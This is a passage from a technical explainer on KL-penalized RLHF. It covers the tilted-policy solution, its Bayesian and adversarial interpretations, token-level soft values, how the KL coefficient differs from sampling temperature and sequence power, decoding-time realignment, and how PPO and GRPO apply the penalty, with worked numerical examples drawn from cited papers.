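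Fan describes ordinary RLHF as approximating the same fit, but the two methods measure closeness to the target differently. Reward-weighted fine-tuning minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalizes a model for missing answers that the target gives. The free-energy objective minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$, so the heavy penalty falls on answers that the target avoids. The solutions can differ when the model can't represent the target exactly. In Fan's experiments with Qwen3 language models, different training methods made nearly identical updates when the sampled answers overlapped well with the target, and diverged when the overlap was poor.

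### A likelihood by stipulation

The factor $e^{\alpha U}$ is sometimes an actual likelihood. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With this reward and $\alpha = 1$, the tilted policy is exactly the base model's distribution over inoffensive text, and any other $\alpha$ gives the evidence too much or too little weight. Most rewards are not log probabilities of anything observed, so Fan calls $e^{\alpha U}$ a "pseudo-likelihood".

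Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, acknowledges that setting the probability of optimality to the exponential of the reward may seem "peculiar and arbitrary", but defends the choice because it leads to a natural posterior. The word "optimality" is loose, since in the four-action example A counts as "optimal" 5% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, even though D is known to be best. The exponential follows if we also assume that rewards that add up must act as independent pieces of evidence. Without that assumption, almost any policy can be read as a posterior, because we can define the likelihood as proportional to $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ whenever that ratio is bounded.

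Levine also shows that conditioning on $O$ can encourage gambling. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, and its base policy picks each half the time. At $\alpha = 2$, conditioning on $O$ makes the agent gamble 85% of the time, because most of the cases that pass the test are lucky gambles. If the agent instead maximizes free energy using each option's expected reward, it gambles only 20% of the time. To prevent the extra gambling, Levine restricts the approximating distribution so that the agent can change its own choices but not the odds of the gamble.

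### The value of exploration

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a more serious objection. An agent that learns from experience should sometimes try an action to find out how good it is, but the standard inference approach does not account for the value of what the agent learns this way.

In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. One gives a reward of 1, another always gives the same unknown reward, either 2 or −2 with equal prior probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. Trying the unknown action once reveals its reward. At worst, the agent gets 3 less in that round than the best known action would have given, and half the time it finds an action that gives 1 more in every later round.

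The inference approach uses only the unknown action's average reward, which is zero. With 100 actions and a uniform base policy, the agent tries it about once in 270 rounds at $\alpha = 1$ and once in 2,000 at $\alpha = 3$, so a higher $\alpha$ makes the agent slower to learn. The calculated "posterior" also has little to do with the real probability that the unknown action is best, which is one half.

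O'Donoghue and colleagues repair the method with K-learning, an algorithm that averages $e^{\alpha U}$ over the possible rewards instead of exponentiating the average reward. In the example, this raises the chance of trying the unknown action at $\alpha = 3$ to about 9%, and the chance approaches certainty as $\alpha$ grows. O'Donoghue and colleagues report an expected total loss from not knowing the answer in advance of at most 2.2 for K-learning and 1.5 for the best possible strategy, while for the standard approach the loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. The same averaging misled the agent in Levine's gamble, but there the luck is drawn afresh each time, whereas here the unknown reward is fixed and a single try reveals it.

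The problem is worse when information takes several steps to reach. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, describe a chain of states with an unknown reward at the far end and a small penalty for each step toward it. An agent using the standard approach turns back about half the time at each step, so it needs roughly a million attempts to complete 20 steps. Their method, VAPOR, approximates the true posterior probability that the optimal policy visits each state, and reaches the end on the first attempt.

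O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the standard approach can work extremely well when exploration is not the bottleneck. Their objection also applies less directly to fine-tuning against a fixed reward model, which can score any answer on request. But training must still find the good answers, and Foster and colleagues show how hard that can be when the base model rarely produces them.

### An opponent who changes the rewards

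The robustness interpretation starts from a different worry, that the stated utilities may be wrong in the most damaging way. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* shows that maximizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent who sees the agent's policy and then lowers its utilities, at an exponentially growing cost. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend the result to decisions over many steps and restate the opponent's cost as a limit. If $\Delta(a)$ is the amount by which the opponent lowers the utility of action $a$, the changes must satisfy

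$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\alpha \Delta(a)} \;\le\; 1$$

The opponent can raise some utilities in order to lower others further. To find the worst case, treat $\Delta$ as a utility function in its own right. The highest free energy that any policy can reach with it is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\alpha\Delta(a)}$, which the limit keeps at or below zero. So for every policy,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

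The opponent reaches this bound by choosing $\Delta(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, which lowers the utility of exactly the actions the agent takes more often than the base policy does. After the worst permitted changes, the agent's expected utility is therefore its original expected utility minus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\alpha$, which is its free energy. The tilted policy maximizes free energy, so it has the highest worst-case expected utility.

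In the four-action example at $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always takes D lets the opponent lower D's utility by 4.61, to −1.61. Against the tilted policy, the opponent does best to lower B, C and D by 0.25, 1.25 and 2.25 and to raise A by 0.75. Every action is then worth 0.75, the certainty-equivalent, so the agent is indifferent among them. Players who randomize in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, are indifferent in the same way. The agent still has a reason to keep the tilted policy, because any other policy has a lower worst-case expected utility.

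A higher $\alpha$ means a weaker opponent. The opponent can lower the utility of an action $a$ by at most $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(a)}$. For D, this bound is 4.61 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.46 at $\alpha = 10$. As $\alpha \to \infty$, the opponent can't lower any action's utility, so the agent can safely maximize. As $\alpha \to 0$, the opponent can make changes of any size provided they don't lower the base policy's average utility, so only the base policy is safe.

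This guarantees that if a proxy reward's error $X = U - V$ stays within the opponent's limit, every policy's expected true utility is at least its free energy. Errors that average zero under the base policy always exceed the limit, but the same argument still gives a guarantee that is lower by $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\alpha X}]$. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the reduction is 0.5 at $\alpha = 4$. If the errors are so heavy-tailed that $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\alpha X}]$ is infinite, there is no guarantee.

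The penalty sets the imaginary opponent's limits, which are not based on any study of how the reward model actually fails. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes KL control as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting it, and recommends improving the reward itself.

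### What α means in each reading

| | Limited processing | Bayesian updating | Caution against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy $\pi_0$ | Behavior before deliberation | Prior | Policy that the opponent cannot make worse on average |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\alpha$ | Cost of deliberation | Penalty for straying from the prior | Most that the opponent can take away |
| Higher $\alpha$ | Cheaper processing | Stronger evidence | Weaker opponent |

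When each action has a single known utility, all three readings give the same policy for the same $\pi_0$, $U$ and $\alpha$. The mathematics therefore can't show which reading is correct. For a trained language model, that depends on how it was trained.

The readings can recommend different policies when the reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) considers a reward model that gives each answer a normal distribution of possible rewards, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Bayesian updating averages $e^{\alpha U}$ over this distribution, as K-learning does, which gives an effective reward of $\mu + \alpha\sigma^2/2$. If a second opponent can shift the distribution toward low rewards, subject to a KL penalty, the effective reward falls to $\mu - \alpha\sigma^2/2$.

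Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base policy and have the same mean reward, but one reward is certain and the other has a standard deviation of 0.5. At $\alpha = 4$, Bayesian updating makes the uncertain answer 7.4 times as likely as the certain one, and the cautious rule does the reverse. If free energy is calculated from mean rewards, the two answers remain equally likely. Hahami and colleagues prefer caution for RLHF because training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For simplicity, they give the second opponent the same coefficient $\beta$ as the KL penalty, but note that the two need not be equal. The formula permits either sign, and the choice depends on whether the chance to learn from an uncertain answer outweighs the danger that it is wrong.

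## Sequences of tokens, and why sampling temperature is a different control

The tilted policy gives a probability to each complete answer, but a language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model therefore reproduces the tilted policy only if it assigns the right probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities depend on how the text might continue.

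### The soft value of a partial text

Let $s$ be a partial text, and let $U$ be the reward of the finished text. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all finished texts that begin with $s$ gives

$$\pi_\alpha(s) \;=\; \frac{\pi_0(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\big[e^{\alpha U}\mid s\big]}{Z_\alpha}$$

where the expectation averages over the base model's completions of $s$. The soft value of $s$ puts this average back into units of reward:

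$$V_\alpha(s) \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\big[e^{\alpha U}\mid s\big]$$

The probability of writing token $t$ after $s$ is the probability of the longer text divided by that of the shorter one, so $Z_\alpha$ cancels:

$$\pi_\alpha(t\mid s) \;=\; \pi_0(t\mid s)\; e^{\alpha\,[V_\alpha(st)\,-\,V_\alpha(s)]}$$

A token becomes more likely than under the base model exactly when adding it raises the soft value. The soft value of a finished text is its reward, and the soft value of the empty text is the certainty-equivalent. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call the change in soft value the soft advantage in *Advantage Matching*. They show that a policy is optimal if and only if it satisfies this rule with soft advantages calculated from its own behavior. They train reasoning models by reducing the squared difference between the rule's two sides.

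Suppose the base model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. A leads to three equally likely texts, with rewards of 3, 0 and 0. B leads to a single text with a reward of 1. The average reward is 1 after either token, so a rule based on average rewards would leave the first token at 60/40. But at $\alpha = 1$, the soft value is 2.00 after A and 1 after B, and the tilted policy picks A 80% of the time. A has the higher soft value because the policy will also tilt the next choice, reaching the text with reward 3 in 91% of the cases that start with A. The expected reward after A is then 2.73, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.73 gives the soft value of 2.00.

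The KL divergence over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Here the first token contributes 0.09 nats and the second 0.59. Developers can therefore apply the penalty token by token without changing the objective, as long as training accounts for each token's effect on later penalties as well as its own penalty.

The soft value is hard to estimate at high $\alpha$ because rare completions can dominate it. Suppose that after token A, one completion in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.001, but the soft value at $\alpha = 10$ is 0.31. A sample of 100 completions will miss the rewarded ones 90% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. If token B leads to a certain reward of 0.2, the correct soft values favor A by 3 to 1, relative to the base odds, while an estimate of zero for A favors B by 7 to 1. A trained model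 doesn't sample completions before choosing each token, so its token probabilities must already reflect what would follow.

### Different inverse temperatures at different steps

The sequential theory predates its use in language models. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) treats a sequence of choices as a tree and calculates values backward from its ends. Applying free energy directly to whole paths gives every step the same inverse temperature $\alpha$. The paper also allows a different one at each step, which requires adjusting the rewards to keep the policy the same.

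Separate inverse temperatures matter when the environment determines some of the steps. In a conversation, for example, the user's replies should have an inverse temperature of zero. Otherwise the calculation assumes the model can make favorable replies more likely, which is the mistake in Levine's gamble.

Ortega and Braun interpret each inverse temperature as the number of samples the agent draws at that step before taking the best. Their theorem shows that the tilted policy and the best of $\alpha$ samples become exponentially close as $\alpha$ grows, but this supports the interpretation only loosely, because both are converging on the best action. In the earlier four-action example, the tilted policy at $\alpha = 3$ picks D 66% of the time, while the best of three draws from the base policy is D only 3% of the time.

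*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) extends the recursion to tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. It adds a second parameter for how far the agent's beliefs about its environment may shift toward the best or worst case. An agent can then have a high $\alpha$ for its own actions and still plan pessimistically. The paper also proves that repeated updating converges to a unique set of values.

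### Three controls called temperature

People who use language models usually know "temperature" as a setting for generating text. This sampling temperature, $T$, raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, at $T = 0.5$ they are squared before rescaling, and in the limit $T \to 0$ the model always writes the most likely token. A third control raises the probability of each whole text to a power $\gamma$ and rescales once, over all texts. In the table, $p$ is the model that generates the text, before or after RLHF.

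| Control | Resulting probabilities | Rescaled over | Uses the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient $\beta = 1/\alpha$ | $\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\beta}$ | Whole texts | Yes |
| Sampling temperature $T$ | $p(t\mid s)^{1/T}$ | Each next token | No |
| Sequence power $\gamma$ | $p(y)^{\gamma}$ | Whole texts | No |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the last two are equivalent. In the example with tokens A and B, squaring the token probabilities gives A a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and B a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so A's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.69. Squaring the text probabilities gives A's three texts a combined weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$ and B's text a weight of 0.16, so A's probability falls to 0.43.

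| | Reward | Base model | Tokens squared | Texts squared | Tilted, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text after A | 3 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Second text after A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Third text after A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Text after B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Probability of A | | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Expected reward | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.39 |

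The sampling temperature depends only on the total probability of each token, whereas the sequence power also depends on how that total is divided among texts. According to Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, the odds under the two methods differ by a factor that depends only on how spread out the continuations of each token are. In the example, A has three equally likely continuations and B has one, so the factor is 3. The odds for A are 2.25 to 1 under the sampling temperature and 0.75 to 1 under the sequence power. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to the rescaling. The methods agree only if the totals used to rescale each token multiply to the same number for every text. In the example, the products are 0.17 for the texts after A and 0.52 for the text after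 B.

A low sampling temperature can reverse which of two texts is more likely. B's text is the most likely one under the base model, but below $T \approx 0.37$ each of A's texts is more likely, and as $T \to 0$ the probability of B's text goes to 0. Raising whole-text probabilities to a positive power preserves their order.

Sampling from the sequence power is harder because it requires information about continuations, as sampling from the tilted policy does. Karan and Du's method repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, rewrites the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability of the whole text. Without any training or reward, it nearly matched a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on a set of mathematics problems and outperformed it on a programming test. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead draws tokens from an approximate distribution and, after each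 one, uses a weight to correct for the approximation.

Such gains don't come from optimizing the task reward. Tomihari and Sato show that if the reward is the base model's own log probability for a text, the tilted policy is $\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha}$, so squaring text probabilities is soft maximization of that reward at $\alpha = 1$. Squaring improves the task reward only if better texts tend to be more likely under the base model. In the table, reward and probability are unrelated, and neither kind of squaring changes the expected reward.

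Lowering the sampling temperature of an RLHF model is not equivalent to having trained it with a higher $\alpha$ either. Even the cleaner whole-text version gives

$$\pi_\alpha(y)^{\gamma} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\gamma\alpha U(y)}$$

which multiplies $\alpha$ by $\gamma$ but also sharpens the base policy. Raising $\alpha$ alone keeps the base odds between equally rewarded answers, while squaring the text probabilities turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1.

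### Soft Preference Learning

The KL divergence is itself a difference of two terms. The cross-entropy is the average of $-\log \pi_0$ under the new policy, so it penalizes texts that the base model finds unlikely. The entropy is the average of $-\log \pi$, so it rewards variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two terms separate weights in a method called Soft Preference Learning. With $\eta$ for the weight on entropy and $\beta$ for the weight on cross-entropy, the best policy is

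$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,e^{U(y)/\eta}$$

Ordinary RLHF is the case $\eta = \beta$. In general, the policy is the ordinary RLHF solution raised to the power $\beta/\eta$ over whole texts, so developers build in a temperature of $\eta/\beta$ for complete answers during training. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the inverse temperature on reward falls from 10 to 5, and each base probability is replaced by its square root.

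Slocum and colleagues developed the method because ordinary RLHF strongly exaggerates majority preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 4-to-1 preference between two answers that the base model finds equally likely becomes odds of about a million to 1. Setting $\eta = 0.2$ reduces the odds to about 1,000 to 1, and $\eta = 1$ restores 4 to 1.

In their main comparison, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences, once with DPO and once with Soft Preference Learning. They varied the sampling temperature of the DPO model from 1 to 1.5 and the whole-text temperature $\eta/\beta$ from 1 to 11. Pairing three measures of quality with three of diversity gave nine trade-offs, and Soft Preference Learning did better on all of them. When they added common techniques that exclude unlikely tokens during sampling, it still beat every alternative on six. DPO often produced nonsense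 at high sampling temperatures. Soft Preference Learning mostly avoided this, although the quality of its text also declined eventually.

They also tested whether variety helps when a model can try a problem many times. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a tuned sampling temperature by 4%. It matched ordinary DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, which is expected if its most likely approach is usually right.

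### Tempered and tilted policies

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* studies the same family of policies but treats the two exponents as free parameters:

$$\pi_{\gamma,\alpha}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\alpha U(y)}$$

Here $\gamma$ "tempers" the base policy and $\alpha$ tilts it toward the reward. At $\gamma = 0$ the base policy has no influence. The method does not require retraining the base model. It draws several answers, adds $(\gamma - 1)\log \pi_0(y)$ to each answer's weighted reward $\alpha U(y)$, and then picks one as in soft best-of-$n$ sampling.

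One experiment used multiple-choice science questions with pictures and an artificial reward model that favored a wrong answer at a set rate. The researchers chose $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ using 200 questions with known answers, then tested them on 4,041 others. Sampling from the base model gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely answer gave 66.1%. The best $\gamma$ was close to zero with an accurate reward model and rose as the reward model became less reliable, so the policy relied more on the base model. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, about the rate of random guessing, the best $\alpha$ was negative, because the reward model's choice had become a useful sign of a wrong answer. Each answer in this test was a single token, so the difference between sampling temperature and sequence power didn't arise.

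A second experiment, on grade-school mathematics, replaced the reward model with the average log probabilities that four small language models gave to each solution. Choosing the weights on 200 solved problems raised Gemma-3-1B's accuracy from 43.7% to 60.1%, while the best version of best-of-$n$ reached 59.4%. The strongest of the four, Phi-3.5-mini, improved only from 81.5% to 83.9%, and best-of-$n$ did slightly better at 84.5%. Both experiments used correct answers to set the weights, but such answers are not available for many of the tasks that RLHF targets.

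### Changing α after training

Developers who keep both the base model and the trained model can change $\alpha$ without changing the power on the base policy. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combine the two models' probabilities with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\pi_0(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\alpha(y)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\alpha U(y)}$$

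The result is the tilted policy at $\lambda\alpha$. $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model, $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained model, and $\lambda = 2$ extrapolates to twice the original inverse temperature. This is exact for whole texts if training reached the tilted policy, but combining whole-text probabilities would again require a sum over all texts, so Liu and colleagues mix the models token by token.

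This approximation multiplies $\alpha$ by $\lambda$ in the token rule but keeps the soft values from the original $\alpha$. In the example with tokens A and B, doubling $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 should raise the probability of A from 80% to 96%, but token-by-token mixing raises it only to 92%. The soft value after A should also rise, because a policy at $\alpha = 2$ is more likely to produce the text with reward 3.

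The approximation worked well in most of the paper's tests. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained a model at $\beta = 0.1$ and varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also retrained models at these values and had a larger language model judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, and both showed that the original penalty was too strong. The gap between them grew with $\lambda$ on a second measure, how often a model gave higher probability to the summary that people preferred. In another task, rewriting a list of arguments as prose, an example at $\lambda = 2$ stayed faithful to the arguments, while one at $\lambda = 5$ copied them word for word and became incoherent.

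Mixing takes about twice the time and memory of ordinary generation, so Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a good $\beta$ and then retraining once. They did this with Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained at $\beta = 0.1$. Its conversation scores stayed near their peak at $\lambda = 0.5$, so they retrained it at $\beta = 0.2$. The conversation score fell slightly, from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 12.7% to 30.0%. The starting model had scored 36.5%, so retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost in the original training.

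Later tests of extrapolation gave mixed results. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, found that $\lambda = 2$ raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 20.2% to 28.6%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the same change lowered the AlpacaEval score from 11.4% to 4.5% but raised the score on another chat benchmark from 11.6% to 19.8%. (The paper lists the same AlpacaEval scores for a third, still smaller model, so one of the entries may be a mistake.)

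Zhu and colleagues also trained a single model to imitate the mixture, which avoids the extra computation of running two. The starting model solved 30.0% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the existing reinforcement-trained model solved 37.5%. The model trained to imitate the mixture solved 41.3% at $\lambda = 1.5$ but 29.6% at $\lambda = 10$. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies realignment to diffusion models, likewise reports that values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 are the most stable and perform best.

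## How KL penalties are used in training and what training reaches

The formula for changing $\alpha$ after training is exact only if training reached the tilted policy $\pi_\alpha$. In practice, training adjusts a network in small steps, using a limited sample of the model's own answers. The details of those steps affect both the value of $\alpha$ and how close the model comes to $\pi_\alpha$.

### The penalty in PPO and GRPO

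Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, has the model answer a batch of prompts and then makes the answers that scored better than expected more likely. Developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward, so that an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

$$U(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer 20 times as likely as under the base policy loses 0.3 in reward, and an answer that has become less likely gains reward. The average log ratio over sampled answers is the usual estimate of the KL divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually add the reward model's score at the end of the answer and spread the penalty over the tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) criticizes this estimate for using only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, although developers can see both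 models' probabilities for every possible next token.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is common in training on mathematics and code, samples several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty is usually added afterward, as a separate term in the training loss. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) also put the penalty in the loss when they describe PPO in *Self-Aligned Reward*, so you can't tell where the penalty is applied from the algorithm's name alone.

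### Holding a target divergence

Ziegler and colleagues did not fix $\beta$. They chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the penalty during training. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, gives the rule:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

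If the model has moved too far from the reference policy, $\beta$ increases, which pulls the model back. Each update changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 updates.

With such a controller, as with a cap on divergence, $\alpha$ results from training instead of being set in advance. If the rewards doubled, the controller would reach the same policy with half the $\alpha$, so developers don't need to know the scale of the reward. Lambert adds that runs with different random seeds end at the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

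Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target success rate for tasks that the model either passes or fails. A 90% success rate requires $\alpha \approx 4.4$ if the base model passes 10% of the time, but only 2.2 if it passes half the time. *FG-ExPO* (2026) adjusts $\beta$ according to the model's accuracy on the current batch, loosening the penalty on hard batches and tightening it on easy ones. Some specialized work still uses controllers with a target divergence. *PowerGenie* (2026), for example, uses one when training a model to design power converters. According to Lambert, most developers have gone back to a small fixed $\beta$ or use no penalty.

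### Reward normalization

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the inverse temperature. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt, and the penalty enters the loss after the division, the objective weighs $U/\sigma$ against $\beta$ times the divergence. The effective inverse temperature is then

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\beta\sigma}$$

which differs from prompt to prompt. If developers instead subtract the penalty from the reward before dividing, the division shrinks both terms equally and $\alpha$ remains $1/\beta$.

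Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, compare three ways of scaling rewards. Dr. GRPO, a revision of GRPO, leaves out the division, and MaxRL divides by the average reward. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ in the loss, the three rules give these effective inverse temperatures:

| Share of answers that pass | No division (Dr. GRPO) | Standard deviation (GRPO) | Average reward (MaxRL) |
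|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 33 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 33 | 11 |
| 99% | 10 | 101 | 10 |

As training raises a model's share of passing answers on a prompt from 50% to 99%, GRPO's effective $\alpha$ grows fivefold at the same $\beta$, so the pressure to concentrate the policy increases when there is little left to gain. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, avoid this by dividing a fixed total reward among the correct answers to each prompt, so each correct answer receives less as the prompt becomes easier. They report gains of up to 12.5 percentage points on a mathematics competition test.

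### Why training stops short of the tilted policy

Han and colleagues trained with rewards of mainly 0 or 1 and $\beta = 0.001$. Jia and colleagues calculate that, under the ideal policy for these values, the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one would be $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, times the base odds. Such a policy would practically never fail a problem that the base model could solve once in a billion attempts. Han and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with GRPO, averaged 53% on five sets of mathematics problems. Part of the shortfall is a failure to generalize, since the model was not trained on these problems, but the gap is large enough to show that $\beta$ had little to do with where training ended.

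One reason is that the run sampled few answers per problem. Each of its 500 steps used 128 prompts, drawn from about 23,000 problems, and sampled eight answers per prompt, which makes about 22 answers per problem. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 80% chance that all 22 answers are wrong, and the model can then improve on that problem only through what it learns from other problems.

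Clipping also slows the approach to the tilted policy. PPO and GRPO stop rewarding a change in a token's probability once it exceeds a set proportion, commonly 20%, within an update. This restrains each update but doesn't determine where a long series of updates will lead. A finite run can therefore end well short of the tilted policy, even if every update moves the policy toward it.

Jia and colleagues varied the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. At ratios of 5,000, 2,000 and 200, the ideal policies are practically identical, because even the lowest ratio multiplies the odds by about $10^{87}$. Yet accuracy leveled off earliest at the highest ratio, while the run at the lowest ratio learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. They caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the ratio as the cause, but since the ideal policies are practically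 the same, the difference in results must come from the path that training took.

A network may also be unable to represent the tilted policy. Dymetman shows this with a model small enough to calculate exactly, which generates three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. The reward is 1 if the first and last tokens match, which happens 35% of the time under the base policy. The trained model chooses the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't apply the rule to every sequence. At $\alpha = 5$, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, where copying the previous token is enough. At $\alpha = 10$, it puts 97% on 000 alone.

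At high $\alpha$, this model passes almost every time and is about 2.1 nats from the base policy. The filtered policy (the base policy conditioned on passing) always passes and is only 1.05 nats from the base policy. The probabilities that the trained model and the filtered policy give to the same event differ by up to 0.67, although a model with the same restriction could reduce this maximum to about 0.37.

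The restriction explains only part of this gap. A model that wrote 000, 111 and 222 in their base proportions would always pass, at a KL divergence of about 1.7 nats, and the restricted network can represent that policy. This policy has a higher free energy than always writing 000, but gradient ascent failed to find it. Dymetman also observed collapse at high $\alpha$ with a network that could represent the filtered policy, and attributed the collapse to the strong pull toward passing answers early in training.

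### Training without a penalty

A penalty of 0.001 per nat is already close to none. According to Dymetman, the 2025 papers that introduced DAPO and Dr. GRPO, both variants of GRPO, argue that developers should drop the KL penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Lambert writes that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so a penalty is less necessary.

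Han and colleagues compared training with and without the KL penalty, using three versions of the reward. The first measures only correctness. GRPO-O1 adds a bonus for short answers, and SA-GRPO adds a bonus for answers that depend closely on the question.

| Method | Accuracy with $\beta = 0.001$ | Accuracy with $\beta = 0$ | Average length with $\beta = 0.001$ (tokens) | Average length with $\beta = 0$ (tokens) |
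|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.37% | 53.97% | 763 | 779 |
| GRPO-O1 | 52.64% | 52.82% | 572 | 634 |
| SA-GRPO | 54.13% | 53.31% | 602 | 560 |

The base model scored 41.48%, so training affected the score far more than the penalty did. But at this $\beta$, the penalty would have reduced the reward by only 0.01 for a model 10 nats from its starting point, so the comparison gives little information about larger penalties.

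In other experiments, training went worse without the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains models to operate graphical interfaces. Without a KL penalty, the variety of their actions fell sharply, and scores on recorded tasks became a worse predictor of success on live ones. The penalty coefficient for the 7-billion-parameter models was only 0.005. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error increased during training when the reward came only at the end and there was no KL term. These models were trained from scratch and had no base model, so the KL term, when used, penalized divergence from the model that had generated the latest answers. The result therefore supports limiting the size of each update, but it gives no evidence about staying close to a base policy.

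### Why unpenalized models stay close to the base model

With $\beta = 0$ the objective is pure reward maximization, with no penalty for moving away from the base policy. In one unpenalized GRPO run of the open model OLMo-2-7B that Lambert shows, the divergence rose and then fluctuated, even as the reward kept climbing over about a million answers.

With pass-or-fail rewards, a policy can earn the maximum reward and stay close to the base model. If the base model passes with probability $p$, the filtered policy, which samples only from the base model's passing answers, always passes and has a KL divergence of $-\ln p$ from the base model. This is 2.3 nats when $p = 0.1$. But every policy that always passes earns the same reward, including one that repeats a single rare answer, so something other than the reward must lead training to a policy close to the base model.

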